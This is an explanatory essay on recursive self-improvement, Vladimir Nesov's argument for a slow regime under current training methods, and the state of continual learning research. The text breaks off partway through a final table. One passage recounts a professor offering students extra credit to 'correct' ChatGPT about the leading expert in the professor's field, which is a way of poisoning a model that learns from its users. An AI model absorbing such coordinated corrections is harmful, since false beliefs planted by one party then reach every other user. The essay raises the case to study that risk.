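# Recursive self-improvement: continual learning, new architectures and the slow regime of current methods

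## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI develops better AI, which is then better at developing AI. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

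Good's passage gives no timescale, but later writers supplied one by comparing chips with brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) described this reasoning as very widespread and gave figures that show its appeal. A neuron can fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred successive steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A 2013 processor can perform roughly 10¹⁴ successive operations in a day, whereas a conversation carried on without a break for the last 150,000 years, at one utterance every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² statements.

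Order matters in this comparison. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky points out that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers and bring out new chips twice as fast, presumably because the later discoveries had to wait for the earlier ones. He suggests that human science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The useful quantity for research is therefore serial depth, the number of successive steps that each depend on what was learned in the one before. An AI that did research at chip speed would seem to have plenty of serial depth, which is the reason for the classical expectation that once AI can improve AI at all, it soon leaves humanity behind.

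By 2013 Yudkowsky had lost some confidence in the part of the argument about speed. Better algorithms seemed a more likely driver than faster hardware, and Yudkowsky could not rule out that the first advanced AI would already use so much computing power that nobody could easily speed it up. The 2013 paper uses Enrico Fermi's 1942 Chicago reactor to illustrate how a small delay can govern a runaway process. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them the average fell below 1. The reaction therefore doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

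Yudkowsky compared the delayed neutrons to slow sensors and slow robotic hands, which might delay an AI that thinks fast. In August 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling on the forum LessWrong, placed the delay in learning itself instead. Whether he is right depends on how current models learn.

### How present models learn

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. It takes in and produces text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers the network multiplies by, and they hold nearly all of the model's knowledge and abilities. The architecture is the design around the weights: how the layers connect, how information from earlier text reaches later text, and how training adjusts the weights.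 Machine-learning papers often use "architecture" to mean only the network's layout. The wider sense, which includes the learning algorithm, suits Nesov's argument better because the designs it concerns learn in a different way.

Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the network gains broad knowledge by predicting the next token over trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at a task whose result a program can grade, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Training then shifts the weights towards whatever the better-scoring attempts had in common. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group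 Epoch AI, describe the "environments" that supply such tasks as central to how the leading companies now train models. They cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Nesov holds that deep skills come from RLVR, which is more like practice than the wide reading of pretraining.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after deployment, but the model can still adapt to what its prompt contains, such as a manual or notes from an earlier session. This in-context learning works within seconds but lasts only as long as the text remains in the prompt. Continual learning would let a model keep what it learns in use. In the weak form, the model would retain and use new information at about the depth of in-context learning. In the strong form, lasting changes to its weights would add deep skills without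 damaging old ones.

All of this costs arithmetic. One floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, is a FLOP. Training runs have a total in FLOP, while hardware has a rate in FLOP per second. How much arithmetic a model needs depends on its size, but size has two meanings, because many large models contain a great number of sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for any one token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters in total, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. The total determines how much memory the chips must provide. The active number determines the arithmetic, and a common rule of thumb for the cost of pretraining is

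C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 saw about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A better method or more hardware can overcome a compute requirement of this kind. A better method reaches the same result with less arithmetic, and the factor saved is its compute multiplier. Chips that generate tokens faster don't by themselves reduce the number of operations. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov's post setting out the slow scenario, therefore treats the amount of compute as the real obstacle to producing a model, one that only the scale of the world's hardware can overcome. This holds as long as the methods stay the same, and a new architecture would change them.

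### Nesov's argument in five premises

Nesov made the case partly in the post and partly in replies to its readers. Laid out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. An AI with strong continual learning would accumulate technological culture quickly. Technological culture is the growing stock of methods and skills from which each new invention starts.
2. Out of that stock the AI would find much more efficient architectures, which turn the same compute into more intelligence. The AI that results would do the same again.
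3. Current methods produce AI that reasons fast but learns slowly, because a lasting new skill has to wait for the next model.
4. Such AI is therefore unlikely to discover strong continual learning quickly, even after it has taken over all the work of building its successors.
5. The slow regime can therefore last for years, until people find the architecture or until compute grows so much that the slow loop itself runs fast.

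The first two premises restate the classical expectation but add a condition. Besides thinking fast, the AI must learn what it invents about as fast as it invents it, so that the next invention can build on it. Smarter models might take longer steps from what they already understand, but Nesov argues that long steps produce little overall progress unless each starts where the previous one ended.

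On Nesov's figures, each improvement leads to the next only slowly with current methods. LLMs generate tokens at roughly 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but each round of extending their deep skills takes weeks to months, because people or AI must prepare new tasks, train a new model on them and deploy it. If a round takes two months, a model running at 100 times human speed does almost 17 years' worth of thinking in that time, and one running at 1,000 times does about 167 years' worth. All of that thinking relies on the deep skills already in the model's weights when the round began. Handing the human part of the work to AI would remove only some of the delay, since much of the time is spent waiting for the training run to finish.

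An obvious objection is that a model can write down its findings for later copies to read. Scientists do this too, and nobody retrains their brains between papers, although in a sense their brains retrain themselves every night. The third premise therefore also needs the claim that written notes convey results but not the depth of skill that training instils, and that the important inventions need that skill. If notes can convey more than results, the gap between reasoning and learning narrows without any new architecture.

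The step from slow learning to late discovery deserves the most suspicion. It requires strong continual learning to be many serial steps away from what anyone understands now. If it is only one or two steps away, a fast reasoner could reach it within a single cycle, and slow learning would be no obstacle. Nesov doesn't deny this possibility. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* claims only that the first slow-learning AIs don't seem to have a significant advantage over humanity in reaching strong continual learning, which is much weaker than claiming they can't reach it. The claim also allows that people might find the architecture first, with present hardware. In the comments, Nesov judged existing compute already sufficient to scale such an invention a long way.

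Either half of the argument could be wrong while the other is right. If current AI can quickly find strong continual learning, and this would lead to rapid invention, the slow regime hardly happens and something like Good's explosion comes early. If current methods are slow and there are no architectures that are much better, the slow regime doesn't end in an explosion, and AI improves through more hardware and ordinary refinements for as long as those last.

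### What "stable" means here

Nesov calls the slow regime stable, meaning that its own normal operation does not end it soon. An outside event can still end it on any day, for example if a human researcher has the right idea and a company with a large data centre tries it. This differs from the usual sense in physics, where a stable state returns to where it was after a push. The slow regime is more like water cooled below its freezing point, which can stay liquid for a long time if nothing disturbs it but freezes at once when a seed crystal drops in.

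Models would keep improving throughout the slow regime, even if it is stable. AI could run the whole model-building cycle by itself, take over a large part of the world's work and design robots, and the regime would still count as slow as long as each lasting gain in deep skill required training a new model. The regime need not be permanent, because a slow loop that runs for long enough, on enough machines, still gets through a lot of research. Nesov expects even the slow-learning AIs to have completed centuries' worth of research by 2045–2050.

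That last expectation depends on compute, so it is only a qualified exit from the regime. Slow-learning AI helps build robots, the robots build factories, and the factories build chips, until model-building cycles take a thousandth of the time they take now. Calling the regime "stable" is defensible, despite the fair objection that it produces the means of its own end, because this route runs through the physical economy and takes many years. In the classical picture, the AI improves its own software and needs no new factories to start.

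### An upper bound on a scenario without breakthroughs

The title *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* is easy to read as a forecast. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humanity. The post's timeline runs from automated model-building in 2028–2032 to superintelligence by 2050 at the latest, and several readers thought this was what Nesov expects. One was surprised because they thought superintelligence was "probably no further than 2030". Another objected that two decades with nothing substantially new would be the longest period without major technical advances since the invention of flight.

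Nesov replied that such a drought was not likely, but too plausible to ignore, and gave even odds of takeoff by 2032. The post describes its end date as an upper bound and says the decisive invention could come at any time, but Nesov later conceded that the framing had not made this clear.

Even odds by 2032 and a date near 2050 are compatible because they concern different quantities. Write T_people for the year in which human researchers find the architecture, with whatever help AI gives them, and T_loop for the year in which the automated loop finds it by brute force, once it has vastly more compute. Takeoff can start at whichever comes first:

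T = min(T_people, T_loop)

The twenty-year timeline is an estimate of T_loop that leaves out T_people. T can never be later than T_loop, so the estimate is an upper bound on T. Someone who accepts it can hold almost any view about T_people. A human breakthrough next spring would bring takeoff forward without showing that the estimate of T_loop was wrong.

This bound is looser than a mathematical one. Nesov excludes a ban, a pause and other disruptions. The timeline also requires an industry of robots that build robots to double about once a year for ten years, increasing its capacity roughly a thousandfold. It assumes that a better architecture exists and that enough cycles of today's methods would find it. Without that assumption, T_loop might be never, and there would be no bound. The date also varies a little. The post gives 2050 as the year by which takeoff certainly becomes feasible,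 while in the comments Nesov gives 2060 as the year after which it won't be happening unless something intervenes. The bound is therefore a conditional claim that, if the compute arrives and the architecture is there to find, the slow regime ends around the middle of the century even if people contribute nothing.

### Two meanings of RSI

Much of the confusion comes from the term RSI itself, whose meaning has broadened. In the older usage, it refers to a system that improves its own intelligence. Yudkowsky observed that people invented agriculture, science and computers but could never use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the algorithms their neurons run. An AI could make all of these changes to itself, which was the reason to expect its growth to look quite unlike human history.

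The newer usage is broader and covers any arrangement in which AI helps to make the next AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a loop of this general kind. Its main result is that growth can't head for a vertical asymptote unless the time for one turn of the loop rapidly approaches zero, which means a lot depends on which loop is meant. An AI company that automates the writing of training tasks, the running of experiments and the training of the next model has RSI in the broad sense, even if its models learn the same way as before. Nesov accepts the broad usage because the companies already talk this way, but calls this kind "prosaic RSI" and the classical kind "strong RSI".

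Prosaic self-improvement is AI automating today's methods to build the next model. Architecture-rewriting self-improvement is AI repeatedly inventing new designs that get more intelligence out of the same compute. The claim that the leading companies will have RSI within a couple of years is plausible for the prosaic kind, while the claim that RSI leads quickly to superintelligence is plausible for the architecture-rewriting kind. Together they don't imply that superintelligence is a couple of years off, though it is easy to draw that conclusion without distinguishing the two kinds. A sceptic can also confuse them, by pointing to a company that has automated its model-building without an intelligence explosion and concluding that Good was wrong. On Nesov's account, that company has not yet tested what Good described.

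The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Companies change their architectures all the time, and automated research would surely find further improvements, some with sizeable compute multipliers. Nesov draws the line based on how learning relates to reasoning, not on the size of any single improvement. An automated laboratory that halves the cost of training by arranging experts better is still on the prosaic side if its models can't master anything new until the next training run.

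## Weak and strong continual learning

Companies usually update a deployed model in separate rounds. In each round, a company collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and only then releases it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the model between rounds to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

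A developer who wants to change this can store new learning in the prompt, in files, in a running internal state, in a small add-on to the weights, or in the weights themselves. These options vary a lot in cost, but how deep a skill each can hold matters more for Nesov's argument.

### Where new learning can go

The prompt is the easiest place to store new experience, because models can already learn from it. As a model reads, the chips store a set of numbers for every token at every layer, called the key-value cache, which the model uses to process later tokens. In DeepSeek-V3 the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens of experience would fill about 70 gigabytes. In the standard design the model reads the whole cache for each new token, which makes long prompts slow and expensive. Models also tend to use a very long prompt less reliably than a short one, and once the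 context window is full, some of its contents must be removed to make room for more.

In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam later found that nearly all of the benefit in such tests came from the example sentences rather than the grammatical explanations. The models were matching new sentences to similar ones more than they were learning the grammar.

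A model can work around the limited length of its context window by writing down what it learns. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a version of this that needs no breakthrough. After each task, the model writes a few short notes, which stay in every later prompt, and longer documentation, which is saved to disk for later copies to look up. If the window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of it, and each of ten tasks a day adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the spare 500,000 tokens last 50 days. By then the company may well have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. If the notes are kept shorter and total 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts well over a year.

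The weak point is the quality of the notes. To write a good one, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy doesn't, and how that copy will react to reading it. Models have often recorded trivia or brought up an irrelevant note in every conversation. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training this skill directly, by scoring a model on how well later copies perform with its notes on both similar and unrelated tasks. This would probably help. But even in this optimistic account, notes supply information, and any gain in intelligence comes only with the next model.

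A recurrent state is a block of numbers that the model rewrites as it processes text. Unlike the cache, it has a fixed size, so the millionth token takes no more computation to process than the thousandth. But new material can overwrite old material, and exact details are lost first. Google's Nested Learning project, published in November 2025, introduced an experimental architecture called Hope, intended to reduce this loss by having some parts of the memory change quickly and others slowly. In principle, a large enough state could hold any skill that a small model's weights can hold.

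Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has 10,000 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 10,000 columns. W has 100 million entries, while B and A together have 320,000. A company can therefore keep a separate adapter for each customer and run them all on top of one shared model. Nesov thinks LoRA usually works almost as well as training the full weights, provided that the training is short. The trouble starts with skills that take so many training steps that a correction of this shape can no longer express them. An adapter also fits only one base model, so each new release forces the company to train it again.

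Full weight updates do not have this ceiling, as RLVR already shows. But nobody has shown how to make these updates repeatedly during use, on whatever experience comes along, without badly damaging the model.

### Forgetting, and the trouble with private weights

When further training damages a model, the cause is usually catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what the model knew before. This happens because the same weights serve many skills. Ordinary pretraining mixes all subjects, so each batch of text pulls the weights in many directions that balance out. Training on one new subject pulls them in only one direction, and nothing in the procedure protects the model's other skills.

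A rough formula shows how the damage grows. Write δ for the change that new training makes to the weights. If earlier training left the model close to a minimum of its error on the old tasks, that error rises by about

½ δᵀHδ

where the matrix H records how sharply the old error curves in each direction. Doubling the change quadruples the damage, and the damage is worst in the directions on which old skills depend most. A light touch-up may therefore do little harm, while the long training that a deep skill needs can do a great deal.

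Brains seem to avoid the problem by having two systems. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually. Developers can imitate part of this by mixing old training data in with the new, which works but adds computation to every small update. The field originally focused on forgetting, but *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that it concentrated on the wrong problems. This argument has some merit, since a model that never forgot anything could still learn very slowly.

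Even with a perfect update rule, giving each user private weights would be commercially difficult. Chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and a single fetch can serve a whole batch of users only if they share the same weights. Private weights also take up storage. At one byte per parameter, a copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 GB, so copies for a million users would take 671 petabytes.

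The company could instead update one shared model from everybody's conversations, but then one customer's secrets, mistakes and deliberate manipulation would reach all the others. A commenter on one of Nesov's posts described a university professor who offered students extra credit for asking ChatGPT to name the leading expert in the professor's field and correcting it if it named anyone else. The scheme couldn't work on a model with frozen weights, but it might have worked on a shared model that learned from its users.

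### Nesov's case for a shallow start

Nesov expects the continual learning likely to arrive soon to be of the weak kind. The reasoning starts by ranking the ways models acquire abilities by depth, with RLVR the deepest and pretraining much shallower. In-context learning needs far fewer examples than pretraining, but Nesov judges it even weaker than pretraining at learning really new concepts. A product that only extends the prompt, or compresses it cleverly, would have the same weakness.

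Nesov gives the example of chess, where in-context learning can't take a model that plays poorly to the level of the best human players, however many games it reads. This is plausible because a prompt holds so few games. DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to master chess in 2017. If the moves of one game take roughly 200 tokens, a million-token prompt holds 5,000 games. People become grandmasters on far fewer games than AlphaZero needed, but playing those games changes their brains.

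Chess may be an unfairly hard case. One reader replied that it takes a lot of compute to learn, and that RLVR is an inefficient way to learn it compared with AlphaZero's self-play and tree search. An agent that can write and run code also doesn't have to learn chess in its own network, because it can write a chess engine, or train a small network through self-play and consult that. A deployed agent could in principle build a specialist this way for any skill that a program can grade. The chess example is therefore most relevant to skills that can't be delegated to a separate program, probably including research taste.

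An obvious thought is that in-context learning is shallow because the place where it keeps things is too small. Nesov's own estimate suggests otherwise. It asks how large a private state a user could have if the provider spent an extra $10 per million tokens on reading it. The state has to travel from the chip's memory to its processors once for every token the model generates, so the speed of that memory sets the limit. Nesov takes a data centre with 400,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, costing $12 billion a year, and a memory speed of 8 terabytes (TB) per second for each chip:

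- $12 billion ÷ (400,000 chips × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.40 per chip-hour
- $10 ÷ $3.40 per hour ≈ 2.9 hours, or about 10,600 seconds
- 8 TB per second × 10,600 seconds ≈ 85,000 TB
- 85,000 TB ÷ 1,000,000 tokens ≈ 85 GB per token

At one byte per parameter, 85 GB holds 85 billion parameters, more than twice the number DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. It is not much more than the 70 GB a million-token cache would need in that model. Nesov estimates that a large model ordinarily costs its provider around $10 per million output tokens. A private state of this size would roughly double that cost, or add $50 for an agent that writes five million tokens in a working day.

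The estimate is generous in assuming that the chip always reads at full speed and in leaving out the cost of storing the state while the user is away. A GB300 has 288 GB of fast memory, so one chip can hold at most three such states, and only if it holds nothing else. A million users would need 85 petabytes of storage. But the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor before capacity became the obstacle, since even a tenth of it, 8.5 GB, would be the size of a respectable small model.

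No known method trains a model to fill such a state with skills as deep as those from RLVR. The main model's weights determine how the state changes as new text comes in, and pretraining shapes those weights to predict the next token, so the state becomes good at holding whatever helps with prediction. To get deeper skills, a developer would have to train the learning process itself. Each training example would be a long stretch of experience in which the model practises a skill. The developer would then have to grade how good the model has become and work out which of its millions of small updates contributed to the result.

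Nesov thinks the lack of a method explains why the companies' enormous hardware budgets haven't already produced strong continual learning, but also that one good idea could supply the missing method.

### Experiments on gaining and keeping

Several groups have tried to reduce forgetting by limiting which weights can change. *The Continual Learning Problem* presents one such method, sparse memory finetuning, which researchers at Meta developed in 2025. Part of the network becomes a large table of memory slots, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Training on new facts changes only the slots that the model uses much more heavily for those facts than for ordinary text. The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters new trivia facts, then measured its score on separate general-knowledge questions. For the same amount of new knowledge, the score fell by 89% with ordinary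 training of all the weights, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method.

The LoRA figure is a warning that even a small adapter can do damage. Leaving the original weights untouched doesn't help much if the adapter spoils every answer. The sparse result is encouraging, but it concerns isolated facts, which are easier to put in separate slots than a skill that has to connect with everything else the model can do.

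Self-distillation comes closer to teaching a model skills. In a method that researchers at MIT and ETH Zurich published in January 2026, the model acts as its own teacher. One copy of the model has a worked example in its prompt. A second copy attempts the task without the example, and training moves its predictions towards the first copy's predictions on the same attempt. This moves what the model learned in context into its weights. Because the model trains on its own attempts, it drifts less from its old behaviour. On a set of science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training on the same examples. It kept its general abilities, which ordinary training damaged, and it could learn three skills one after another without losing the earlier ones.

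This is probably the best evidence that lasting weight updates need not be destructive. It also illustrates Nesov's worry. The teacher is the same model with a better prompt, so training can't take the model much beyond what it can already learn in context. The method did badly with a smaller model, presumably because its in-context learning was too weak to make it a useful teacher. It also took about two and a half times as much compute as ordinary training.

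Test-time training goes furthest towards training the learning process. The model keeps updating some of its weights as it reads, by predicting the next token of the text, and an earlier training phase prepares it to benefit as much as possible from these updates. A 3-billion-parameter version from December 2025 used longer texts as well as a standard model with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding one specific detail in a long text. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to learn through its weights during use, but this model learns to predict text, which is at the shallow end of Nesov's ranking.

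Other developers leave the weights unchanged and let an agent improve its own written toolkit. gentic.news reports that one such system, Memento-Skills, achieved relative improvements of 26.2% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and 116.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. More than doubling a score without training is serious evidence that notes can help. It is less clear how far this approach would go, because both tests consist of separate questions. An agent can gain a lot on them by collecting good procedures for search and checking, without having to build one hard idea on top of another.

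No method is best overall in comparisons on tasks that change over time. Methods that work through the prompt adapt quickly to each new stage but then do worse on later ones. Distillation accumulates knowledge steadily but has trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use takes in changed facts best, as long as the reward signal is clean, but in real work the signal is often noisy.

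The most important result for self-improvement may be a negative one from a June 2026 paper, *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*. As Turing Post describes it, repeated cycles of learning from experience could collapse instead of compounding when the agents absorbed their experience badly. Nesov's first premise requires the AI to make hundreds of successful updates in a row, each relying on the last, and an error that is harmless in one round can become fatal if every round repeats it.

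### What the companies have released

gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) reports a forecast by Sholto Douglas of Anthropic that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nesov noted that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made vague announcements to the same effect, and guessed that the products would be closer to an unlimited prompt than to a model that rewrites its weights.

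The best-documented release fits that guess. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a new memory system for ChatGPT based on what the company calls "dreaming", in which a background process goes through a user's past chats and builds up memories. The user can read and correct a summary of them. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for successful factual recall as 82.8%, up from 41.5% in 2024. This is real progress on something that annoyed users, but the figure only measures recall of facts about the user. Remembering a user's job and diet does not make the model better at that user's work or anyone else's.

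Weights can also be updated quickly for some narrow tasks. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it was retraining the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, based on whether users accepted or rejected them. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. New weights followed the experience they were trained on by only a couple of hours. This was possible because the model was learning a single task, feedback was instant and free, and all users shared the same improvement. Few skills meet all these conditions, but for those that do, Nesov's description of lessons taking weeks or months is already out of date.

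### Patel on gradual arrival and slow learners

If continual learning comes in degrees, there may never be a single moment when it is solved. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes this view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, comparing continual learning to in-context learning. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning worked and was powerful, but researchers were still improving it years later. Patel expected the companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but he thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

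Patel also concludes that the first company to get there won't dominate the market, because its rivals will use the product, work out how it was done and copy it. Learning from deployment should also bring diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each bring back many lessons, but the millionth is unlikely to learn anything important that all the others missed. This is a good argument about competition between companies but a weaker one against Nesov's fast regime, which depends on inventions that build on each other and not on a million copies doing similar jobs.

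Patel uses a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher to show how easy it is to overlook the practical value of human learning. The biologist's work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A human assistant would learn the task from a few corrections.

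*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, June 2026) compares how much data people and AI models learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience.

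Larger models learn more from each example, so one might hope that scale will close the gap. Patel answers with the scaling law that DeepMind fitted in 2022 in its work on the Chinchilla model. It gives a model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants, with α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. For a model that makes the best use of its compute, the parameter term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all, so it could reach the same error with less data, but only by a factor of

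(1 + β/α)^(1/β) ≈ 8.5

which Patel rounds to 10. Against a gap of 100,000 or more, that is very little.

The comparison is imperfect because the law measures error at predicting the next token. People are much worse at this than language models, so the law can't directly show how efficiently either learns anything useful. A small improvement in prediction might also bring a large improvement in learning from a prompt. Another common objection is that evolution did the pretraining for humans. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain the brain's connections, and this seems right, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to less than a gigabyte. Evolution could still have supplied a very good learning algorithm, but the models lack such an algorithm.

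Sample efficiency matters for continual learning because experience on the job is scarce. In RLVR a model may attempt the same task hundreds of times, but a deployed agent usually gets one attempt, often without a clear grade. A month of one company's work is also a tiny training set. So even a method that prevented all forgetting would not give an agent deep skills from its daily work unless the agent also learned much more from each day.

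Patel finds it "super implausible" that automated researchers without the learning ability of a child will discover the algorithm for human-like learning. This is a stronger form of Nesov's fourth premise. A long reply to the December essay argues instead that automated researchers wouldn't need any special insight. They would only have to speed up ordinary AI research, which could compress the remaining 5 to 15 years into 1 to 3. The reply adds that thousands of copies could collect experience, notice what they were bad at, and build the training for it, so the group might learn a new job faster than a person does even if each copy learned slowly. It concedes that this wouldn't work for skills like winning a war, since a thousand copies can't each be sent to a different war. Inventing a new kind of learning algorithm seems to lie somewhere between learning a job and winning a war, because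 small experiments are inexpensive and plentiful but the decisive ones may be expensive and few.

### Byrnes on imitation

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI and its safety, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model can't pick up people's ability to learn by imitating them, however well it does so and even though human writing is full of people learning things. He means the kind of learning that turns a 15-year-old into a leading expert at 35. Such learning brings new ways of thinking as well as new information, can build on itself without an obvious limit, and doesn't need an expert to copy.

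The argument uses an old Atari-playing program, a deep Q-network, which starts untrained and improves over a million rounds of practice. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is trained on the entire process to predict each move. Its weights are then frozen, and it has to continue as the program would have. To do that accurately, it would have to reproduce in its temporary internal activity what the program did by changing its weights a million times. Byrnes considers this hopeless in practice, because the only realistic way to find out where a million steps of learning lead is to carry them out, which means running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

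Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data without any linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given the best textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve tricky new problems or develop the subject further. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and a network has only a limited number of layers in which to work through a chain of concepts like this before it must produce its next token. It then starts again with the same weights, so it understands the textbook no better than before.

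The strongest reply in the discussion came from a reader who pointed out that a model can think in writing. Each token it writes carries the result of all its layers back to the first layer, so the chain of reasoning can be as long as the text. If the model wrote itself a good enough explanation of a new concept, it might then understand the concept immediately at later steps. The key-value cache would then serve the same purpose as changed weights. Byrnes answered that the model's notes are only a longer textbook, which it must still understand from scratch at every token. The reader conceded that present models are bad at this, but thought that reinforcement learning could teach them to write better explanations for themselves, and that AI research may not require anything as deep as a new linear algebra.

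Nobody has run the experiment at full scale, and the two sides mostly disagree about how much understanding text can convey. The Kalamang result slightly favours Byrnes, since the models benefited from examples and hardly at all from explanations. But those models were not trained to explain things to themselves, while later reasoning models have been trained extensively to reason in text.

Byrnes's claim is also narrow, ruling out only the route to strong continual learning in which the ability emerges from copying people. Developers could still add a proper learning algorithm to a language model, and Byrnes expects somebody to invent one sooner or later. Another reader raised Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, in which a second network is trained to predict the result of thousands of training steps and can immediately turn a document into a LoRA adapter. Byrnes liked the idea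 but didn't count it as real continual learning, because it stores a document's contents without discovering anything new.

### A test for the strong form

Claims to have solved continual learning will be hard to judge from ordinary benchmarks. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, has complained that these measure how capable agents are, not how much they learn. A test of the strong form has to teach the model something it can't already know, then check both the new ability and the old ones.

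A game as deep as chess would do, if someone invented it after the model's training data ended. Before the test, the examiners measure a wide range of the system's existing abilities. They also train a separate copy on the game with ordinary RLVR, to see how well a model of this size can play. Then they leave the deployed system alone with the rules and some opponents for a few weeks, with a fixed compute budget and no engineers. It has arrived at strong continual learning if it meets all of the following conditions:

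- With its notes and any programs it has written taken away, it plays about as well as the copy that had RLVR.
- Its scores on the old abilities have not dropped.
- It can go on to a second game that presupposes mastery of the first, then a third, and the tenth takes no longer than the second.

The examiners should also give the system's notes to a fresh copy. If the fresh copy plays just as well, the skill was in the notes. That would be evidence against Nesov's third premise, which requires that notes fall short of trained skill.

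A game is still an easy test, because it has a winner and the system can grade its own practice. Research often has no such clear measure of success. Byrnes offers a harder test, in which a data centre full of AIs is sealed off from the world for the equivalent of a hundred years. Human geniuses given a century would produce new sciences and new schools of philosophy. A smaller test could seal the systems off for a month with one unfamiliar field, then ask specialists whether the resulting work contained any concept the systems did not have at the start.

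## Whether fast learning lets AI accumulate technology faster than humanity

Suppose an AI passes all of these tests and can add deep skills to its weights while it works. Nesov's first premise is that such an AI would accumulate technological culture much faster than humanity does, because it could master each invention quickly enough to use it in building the next.

In electronics, engineers had to learn to make transistors before they could put several on one piece of silicon, and they had to get good at that before anyone could design a microprocessor. An engineer in 1940 who thought a thousand times as fast as everyone else, but could acquire new skills only once every two months, might work out on the first morning that a transistor was possible. They would still handle transistors like a beginner until the two months were up, and the microprocessor would stay out of reach. If they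 could learn as fast as they thought, they might be an expert on transistors by lunchtime and start on the integrated circuit that afternoon.

### Reach and cycle time

Suppose an AI can take d steps beyond its trained understanding before it needs a new model, and each model-building cycle lasts T months. The AI then advances about d/T steps a month. If a step is the progress a human field makes in a month, an AI with d = 2 and T = 2 advances at the same pace as the field, because its slow learning cancels the advantage of its fast thinking.

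The fraction d/T leaves out the time the AI spends on the steps themselves. If each step takes a time τ, the pace is

d / (T + dτ)

At 100 times human speed, a step that takes people 30 days takes the AI 0.3 days. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Case | d | T (days) | τ (days) | Steps per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human field | – | – | 30 | 1 |
| Slow learner, 100 times human speed | 2 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
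| Slow learner, 1,000 times human speed | 2 | 60 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
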